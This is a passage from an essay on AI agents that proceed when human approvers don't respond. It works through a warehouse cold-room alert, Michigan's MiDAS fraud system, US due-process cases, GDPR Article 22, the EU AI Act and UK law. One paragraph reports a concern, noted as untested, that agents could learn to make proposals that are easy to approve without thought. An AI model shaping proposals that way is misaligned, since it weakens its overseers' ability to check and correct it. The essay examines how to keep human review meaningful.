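| Action | Raise alert threshold, cold room 3, from 5°C to 8°C | What someone has to answer for |
| Notice delivered | 2:10 a.m., to the on-call engineer's phone | Whether she could have known |
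| Notice opened | Not before the timeout | Whether her silence could mean anything |
| Answer or timeout | Timeout at 2:15 a.m., no human answer | Whether anyone approved or refused |
| Who set the default | Operations director, 4 March: continue after 5 minutes | Who decided for unanswered requests |
| Undo deadline | 6:00 a.m., first truck leaves | When the review stops being useful |
| Review due | 9:00 a.m., day engineer | Who was supposed to check, and when |
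| Review done | 9:04 a.m., threshold restored to 5°C | Whether the check took place |

The sixth and seventh rows show the mistake before it does any harm. The review comes three hours after the undo deadline. Software could compare the two times at 2:10 and refuse to act if nobody has responded. If the director never changed the timeout, the fifth row should read "vendor's preset, never changed", which is also worth knowing before an accident.

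"Notice opened" proves that someone opened the message, but not that the engineer read it carefully or agreed with it. The entry also lets the company monitor her. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse data about how people oversee agents to evaluate those people's performance. A manager could take the third row by itself and discipline the engineer for sleeping, and the log would then help produce moral crumple zones. This is a good reason to name whoever set the default in the same entry, so that anyone who quotes the engineer's row also sees that name.

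A tamper-proof log can still contain false entries. HiveMQ's *Configure an Agent* describes an audit trail in which each record is mathematically linked to the one before, so that any later change is detectable. This would prove that nobody had altered the entry since 2:15, but if the software had wrongly written "approved" at 2:15, the audit trail would preserve that error. HiveMQ also has no screen for viewing these records, so the day engineer would have to retrieve them from a file or database outside the platform.

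Counting timeouts as approvals can also mislead the agent. Suppose the engineer approves 80 percent of the requests she answers during the day and answers none at night. If timeouts count as approvals, the agent appears to have a 100 percent approval rate at night. The distinction matters for HiveMQ's agents, which use the responses to their requests to adjust later decisions. HiveMQ tells them whether a person responded or the request timed out. Mitchell and colleagues fear that careless approvals could train agents to make proposals that are easy to approve without much thought. They have no experiment showing that this happens, but an agent that learned from timeouts as if they were approvals would be using feedback that no person gave.

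### The people who have to find out

If a company must approve each action the system recommends, it has to do some work before it can affect anyone. If the system goes ahead when nobody responds, much of that work shifts to the people it affects, who have to discover the action and contest it afterwards.

The customer the online shop locked out at 2:15 sees only that the login doesn't work. He may think he has forgotten his password, reset it, and fail again. To object, he would have to work out that the shop had blocked his whole network, find someone to tell, and persuade them that he isn't an attacker. If 300 customers each spend 15 minutes on this, they lose 75 hours in total so that an engineer can skip a check that might have taken five minutes. People Michigan's automated system wrongly accused of unemployment fraud faced a similar task with far more at stake.

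Green notes, citing the legal scholar Danielle Citron, that people subject to automated decisions often get no notice of them and no real chance to inspect or challenge them. When a system acts on a recommendation that nobody has confirmed, it adds another obstacle, because the affected person will naturally assume that somebody at the company made the decision. That person might argue harder if they knew that nobody had looked at it yet.

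People may also blame themselves. Elish worries that people who think they caused an accident won't use their legal rights. She suspects that outsiders can also become moral crumple zones. Other drivers ran into the back of Google's self-driving test cars surprisingly often, and Google blamed the human drivers in its reports. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected, in which case both sides contributed. A customer who thinks they keep mistyping a password, when it was correct all along, is in a similar position.

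A company can take back part of this burden by telling people what happened. The shop's login page could say that an automated system has blocked the network, that no employee has checked the block yet, that someone will do so by 9 a.m., and how to get in sooner. This might help an attacker a little, but the attacker will soon notice the block anyway. The message could also speed up the review, since an objection at 3 a.m. could wake a second engineer.

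No such message could have helped the twelve people who fell ill. They had never heard of the cold room, and the warehouse knew which shops it supplied but not who ate the food. They could have contested the agent's decision only after becoming ill, and only by first tracing their illness through a shop and a delivery to an alarm that never went off. When the people affected can't find out in time, the company has to check the decision itself, in this case by having someone read the cold room's temperature log before the truck leaves.

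## Does the law allow a system to act first and hear objections afterwards?

In the United States, a government agency may sometimes act before hearing objections, depending mainly on what the affected person loses while waiting for a hearing. Under European and British data-protection law, the answer depends instead on whether a human took part in the decision.

The American rule comes from the Constitution, which forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The rule protects someone whose benefits a state agency wants to stop, but not a customer locked out by an online shop, because the shop isn't part of the government.

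### What the government owes before it stops paying

In the late 1960s, New York City ended welfare payments first and held a full hearing later. A caseworker who thought a recipient no longer qualified discussed the matter with him and then consulted a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. If that official also agreed, payments stopped at once. The recipient could appear before a hearing officer and question witnesses only after payments had stopped. If he won, he received the money he had missed.

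In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a hearing after welfare payments stop comes too late, because stopping them could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court therefore required a simpler hearing beforehand. The recipient must be able to speak in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer, and the decision-maker must not have helped make the original decision.

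The city had argued that holding hearings only after payments ended saved money, because most recipients did not challenge the decision. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more but found that the saving did not justify the delay. It also observed that someone looking for his next meal is in a poor position to challenge a welfare office, which is a good reason not to treat his silence as agreement. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people to whom it owed nothing. The majority conceded that the government could probably never recover that money.

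*Goldberg* doesn't always require a hearing first. The Court cited earlier decisions that let officials seize mislabelled vitamins or food unfit to eat and hold the hearing later. So an inspector could have seized the food in the warehouse's cold room before hearing the company, because a delay might have made people ill, while a wrongful seizure would have cost the company only money.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to end disability benefits before a hearing. Eldridge had filled in a questionnaire about his health in March 1972. After obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the state agency wrote to him that it believed he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He replied by letter, but the agency did not change its view, and his benefits ended after July.

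The Court found this sufficient. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need, and doctors could present most of the relevant evidence in writing. A person who won at the later hearing would get back payments, but the wait between the last payment and a decision after the hearing was more than a year, and back payments couldn't undo the harm the Eldridges suffered without benefits. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that they had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

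To decide what process a person is due, American courts still weigh the three factors that *Mathews* set out:

1. The private interest that the official action affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would require.

This resembles the cost rule for acting on silence, but it counts the affected person's loss from the start, while a company using the cost rule may leave that loss out.

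The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about how to measure mistakes. The beneficiaries' supporters pointed out that 58.6 percent of the decisions appealed to a hearing were reversed. The government preferred to count those reversals as a share of all denials, which gave 3.3 percent. The Court treated neither figure as decisive. It was right to be cautious, because appeals are little evidence of how many uncontested denials were wrong, and the same is true of YouTube's video removals.

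#### The three factors and an unanswered recommendation

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent that recommends ending someone's disability payments. A caseworker has five days to reject the recommendation, and the payments stop if she doesn't answer. The claimant can ask for a hearing afterwards.

The first factor is the same as it was for Eldridge, but the second is much less favourable to the government. In his case, a physician and a trained evaluator had assessed the evidence together, an examiner at the Social Security Administration had reviewed their decision, and he had been able to respond to it. The Court accepted a late hearing partly because of these checks. If the caseworker never opened the agent's message, nobody has checked the evidence, and having her read the file would supply the missing safeguard.

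Invented numbers can illustrate the third factor. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 such recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a caseworker would catch 50 of those. Each check takes half an hour and costs $20. Each benefit is worth $50 a day, so every day of delay also costs the government $50 for each person who no longer qualifies.

| Time the check takes to happen | Cost of checking | Extra benefits paid | Cost per person spared a wrongful cut-off |
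|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $20,000 | $45,000 | $1,300 |
| 30 days | $20,000 | $1,350,000 | $27,400 |

An agency that can check within a day would find it very hard to explain why it didn't. An agency with a month's backlog has a better financial argument, but it created the backlog. The Court made a similar point in *Goldberg* when it told the state to reduce its costs by holding prompt hearings. Courts don't decide such cases on cost alone, and the Court said in *Mathews* that cost isn't controlling. On these facts, though, an agency would struggle to defend stopping payments merely because a caseworker didn't respond, especially if the claimant had received no notice either.

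### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

Michigan went further. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency wanted software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, and in October 2013 it opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The federal trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan, and later the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) described how it handled suspected fraud:

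1. MiDAS compared a claimant's statements with other records, such as those of employers, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to respond.
3. If she chose certain answers or didn't return the questionnaire, a logic tree led to a finding of fraud.
4. MiDAS issued a notice of the finding, which she could protest within 30 days.
5. If she didn't, the finding became final. The state could then demand the benefits back with penalties, deny her new benefits, intercept her tax refund or take money from her wages.

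Many flags came from a crude calculation. According to the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a person's income for a quarter evenly across every week. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. MiDAS would assign him $500 in each week, so his truthful reports would look false.

The questionnaire should have allowed claimants to correct such errors, but it didn't include the agency's reasons for suspecting them. It often went to an online account that the claimant had stopped using when the benefits ended. If honest and dishonest claimants abandon their accounts equally often, a missing reply is no evidence of fraud. Yet fraud requires intent, and MiDAS inferred intent from the missing reply. If the claimant then didn't respond within thirty days, the finding became final.

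MiDAS didn't request confirmation of its findings from an employee, so strictly speaking this wasn't provisional action by default. The deadline was for the person accused. If the agency had sent each finding to a caseworker and acted when she didn't respond, it would have added a third failure to respond to the other two, without adding a check.

According to a published summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Michigan Auditor General reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93 percent, or about 20,500, didn't involve fraud. The court was deciding whether the claimants' lawsuit could proceed, so nobody had tested the figure at trial. The figure also doesn't separate people who failed to reply from people who chose the wrong answer, and some of those cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. But even if the true share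 were half as large, the system would have wrongly accused thousands of people. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

Two of the claimants who sued show how the later review worked. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) gives these dates:

| | Grant Bauserman | Teddy Broe |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's finding | December 2014 | July 2014 |
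| Amount demanded | $19,910 | More than $8,000 |
| Objection | Online, within the deadline | April 2015, after the deadline |
| Tax refund taken | June 2015 | May 2015 |
| Finding reversed | September 2015 | November 2015 |

Broe missed the notices because they went to an online account he no longer used, and the agency at first rejected his appeal as late. Bauserman did everything he was supposed to do, and the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, but the agency still took his refund before considering his evidence. A right to object before collection offers little protection if an objection doesn't stop the collection.

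Both men eventually got their refunds, but each waited months. Counting only completed reversals would make both cases look like successes for later review, because it would leave out the delay.

### What the courts decided about MiDAS

Bauserman and Broe relied on the due process clause in Michigan's constitution. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The unemployment statute offered no adequate remedy because the claimants were challenging the use of MiDAS itself, not asking for another appeal about their benefits.

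The vote was 4 to 3. Two of the dissenters thought the legislature alone should decide whether people can claim damages for constitutional wrongs. The third would have kept the test that Michigan's Court of Appeals had often used, and thought it ruled out damages in this case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), the ruling allowed about 40,000 workers to sue. The court had to assume that the claimants' account was true, so the ruling didn't establish that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. Michigan's attorney general announced a $20 million settlement that October.

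In the federal case, Patti Cahoo and others alleged that the state had ended people's benefits and seized their tax refunds without first giving them a meaningful hearing. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit held that this, if true, violated a right that any reasonable official would have known about. The officials therefore couldn't claim qualified immunity at that stage, because it protects officials from paying damages only if they haven't violated a clearly established right.

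The trial court had refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, and by 2023 only four of them remained in the appeal. All four had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them, and they lost money only months or years later. Before they lost any money, the agency had sent them notices, and they could have protested and then appealed through several further stages. The Sixth Circuit found no precedent clearly establishing that this process was unconstitutional, so it gave the two remaining supervisors immunity. It expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices had been constitutional.

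The supervisors won the 2023 case because the law wasn't clear enough to make them pay personally, so the decision does not amount to approval of MiDAS. The majority called the program difficult to defend as policy and said it made no sense to let a computer make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent. The Eastern District of Michigan had earlier found that the forms did not adequately tell people the agency was accusing them of fraud.

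The judges disagreed most about when the harm occurred. Judge Batchelder, dissenting, said it occurred when MiDAS made its finding, so the appeals came after it. The majority said it occurred only when the state took the money, so the appeals came before it. Baum and Laux's distinction between correcting a decision before and after it takes effect leads to the same disagreement. The majority's view fits the financial loss better, since a claimant who successfully protested within 30 days might never lose any money. The dissent's view fits people who first learned of the accusation when their refund disappeared, because they hadn't known that the period for objecting had begun.

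The majority also said that technology had "nothing to do with it", and that it would have decided the same way if employees had done all the work. So a designer can't use the novelty of AI agents as a defence, and an affected person needs to prove more than that a machine made the decision.

The claimants also complained that the post office had returned some notices as undeliverable. This complaint looks weaker than others they made, but it may matter more for future systems. The Sixth Circuit held that the two supervisors weren't responsible for deliveries, but it acknowledged *Jones v. Flowers*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision that required officials to take reasonable further steps after a certified letter about a tax sale came back. By the same reasoning, software shouldn't start the period for objecting when its records show that the notice never arrived.

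### Is a decision "solely" automated if nobody answered?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also binds private companies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan would normally qualify, but locking a customer out of an online shop for one night probably wouldn't.

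The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by EU or national law, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. For contracts and consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Within these exceptions, European law allows a system to act first and hear objections afterwards.

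Outside them, the answer may depend on the word "solely". The EU's Court of Justice examined a related question in 2023 in *SCHUFA*, case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, neither company might have to answer for the automated part, and the woman would lose her protection.

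Suppose a bank's agent recommends closing an account, an employee has an hour to object, and the bank closes the account when she doesn't respond. There are good arguments that this decision is solely automated:

- The employee contributed nothing to the result. As Baum and Laux note, many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a person without whom the process can't produce a decision. An hour in which to object doesn't meet that requirement.
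- In *SCHUFA*, a human at the bank could still have ignored the score, and the Court nevertheless found an automated decision. The case for finding one is stronger if no human did anything.
- If an unanswered email were enough, any company could avoid Article 22 by sending one. The European data-protection authorities' guidelines warn companies not to fabricate human involvement, and ask for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

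The bank can also argue that its employee had real power to stop the closure and that the article doesn't say she has to press a button. If she read the recommendation, checked the account and deliberately let the closure proceed, she exercised more judgment than a colleague who approves everything without looking. It would be odd if the law protected customers from her decision but not from her colleague's.

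The bank's closure is still an automated decision even though a manager chose the one-hour rule. People write the rules for every automated system, so Article 22 would never apply if choosing the rule were enough to make the decision human. Having somebody review the closure next week doesn't make it any less automated either, because Article 22 lists human intervention among the safeguards for automated decisions.

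The bank's best argument therefore covers only recommendations that the employee read and considered. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply, and a timeout doesn't prove that she read anything. Unless the bank can prove that she did, its safest course would be to treat every closure after a timeout as solely automated, and either use one of the three exceptions or wait for an answer.

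#### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is going wrong, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

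None of this generally requires approval of each action. A veto window can satisfy Article 14 if the overseer has enough time and information to use it. Baum and Laux therefore see Article 14 as requiring a different kind of human involvement from Article 22 of the GDPR. A company could have an excellent overseer under Article 14 and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22. A five-minute veto window at night with nobody on duty, however, would be hard to call effective oversight under Article 14, even if somebody reviews the log promptly in the morning.

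Article 14 requires approval before action in one case. If a system identifies a person remotely by their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the action is blocked if either of them doesn't respond. There are exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

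The AI Act might not apply to a European copy of MiDAS. MiDAS used logic trees, and the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, since it covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

### Britain allows more and relies on safeguards

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. A company may now generally automate significant decisions if it has a lawful basis for using the data. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

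In exchange, the company has to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. This is close to acting first and hearing objections afterwards. The duty to inform matters most, because people can use the other safeguards only if they know about the decision. Broe would have had the right to contest the finding and get a human to intervene, but he couldn't have used either right until he heard of the finding.

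The Act also defines "solely automated", a term European lawyers argue over. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An employee who never opened a request wasn't involved, but the wording leaves room for argument about one who read it and chose not to object. The Act lets a minister resolve such questions through regulations that specify which cases count as meaningful involvement.

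A British bank has less reason than a German one to pretend that an unanswered request was a human decision, because it can usually admit that the decision was automated and still go ahead, as long as it provides the safeguards. This may make records more accurate, but it also exposes more people to decisions that nobody has checked.

### When the authority's silence grants the request

Some laws deliberately treat an authority's silence as approval, but for the benefit of the person waiting. Under Article 13 of the EU's Services Directive of 2006, an authority must decide on a business's application within a period it has fixed and published in advance. If it doesn't respond in time, the authorisation counts as granted under paragraph 4.

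Suppose a tour guide applies for a permit and the city has eight weeks to decide. If the city misses that deadline because it lost her file or has too few staff, she can start work. The city knew the deadline, having set it, and could have stopped her by refusing the permit. In Michigan, by contrast, the agency set the deadline for a claimant to answer a questionnaire she might never have seen.

| Procedure | Who doesn't respond | What happens | Who benefits |
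|---|---|---|---|
| Services Directive, Article 13(4) | The authority | It grants the permit by default | The applicant |
| MiDAS questionnaire | The claimant | MiDAS finds fraud | The agency |
| MiDAS notice | The claimant | The finding becomes final | The agency |
| AI Act, biometric match | Either of two checkers | Nobody may act on the match | The person identified |

The directive also avoids several faults of the timers in AI agents. The period starts only when the application is complete. The authority can extend it once if the case is complex, but must explain why before the original period ends. When it acknowledges the application, it must state the deadline and, where the rule applies, that silence will count as approval. Claude Code's question timer was unannounced, so its users got much less information.

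Under tacit approval, the city may grant a permit to an unqualified guide because nobody read her application, and the deadline is most likely to pass when the office is overworked. Since 2014, France has treated two months of official silence as acceptance of many kinds of request. French authorities can withdraw an unlawful approval within four months, after which the person who received it can normally rely on it.

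The directive's exceptions deal with harm to others. It excludes some services, including healthcare, financial services and gambling. For the rest, a country may choose a different default where an overriding public interest justifies it, and the directive expressly counts third parties' legitimate interests as one. A city could therefore treat a tour guide's application as approved if it doesn't reply in time, but not an application for a nightclub below a flat. An agent's request to raise the alert threshold in a cold room is more like the nightclub application, because a careless approval would harm people who neither make the request nor decide on it.
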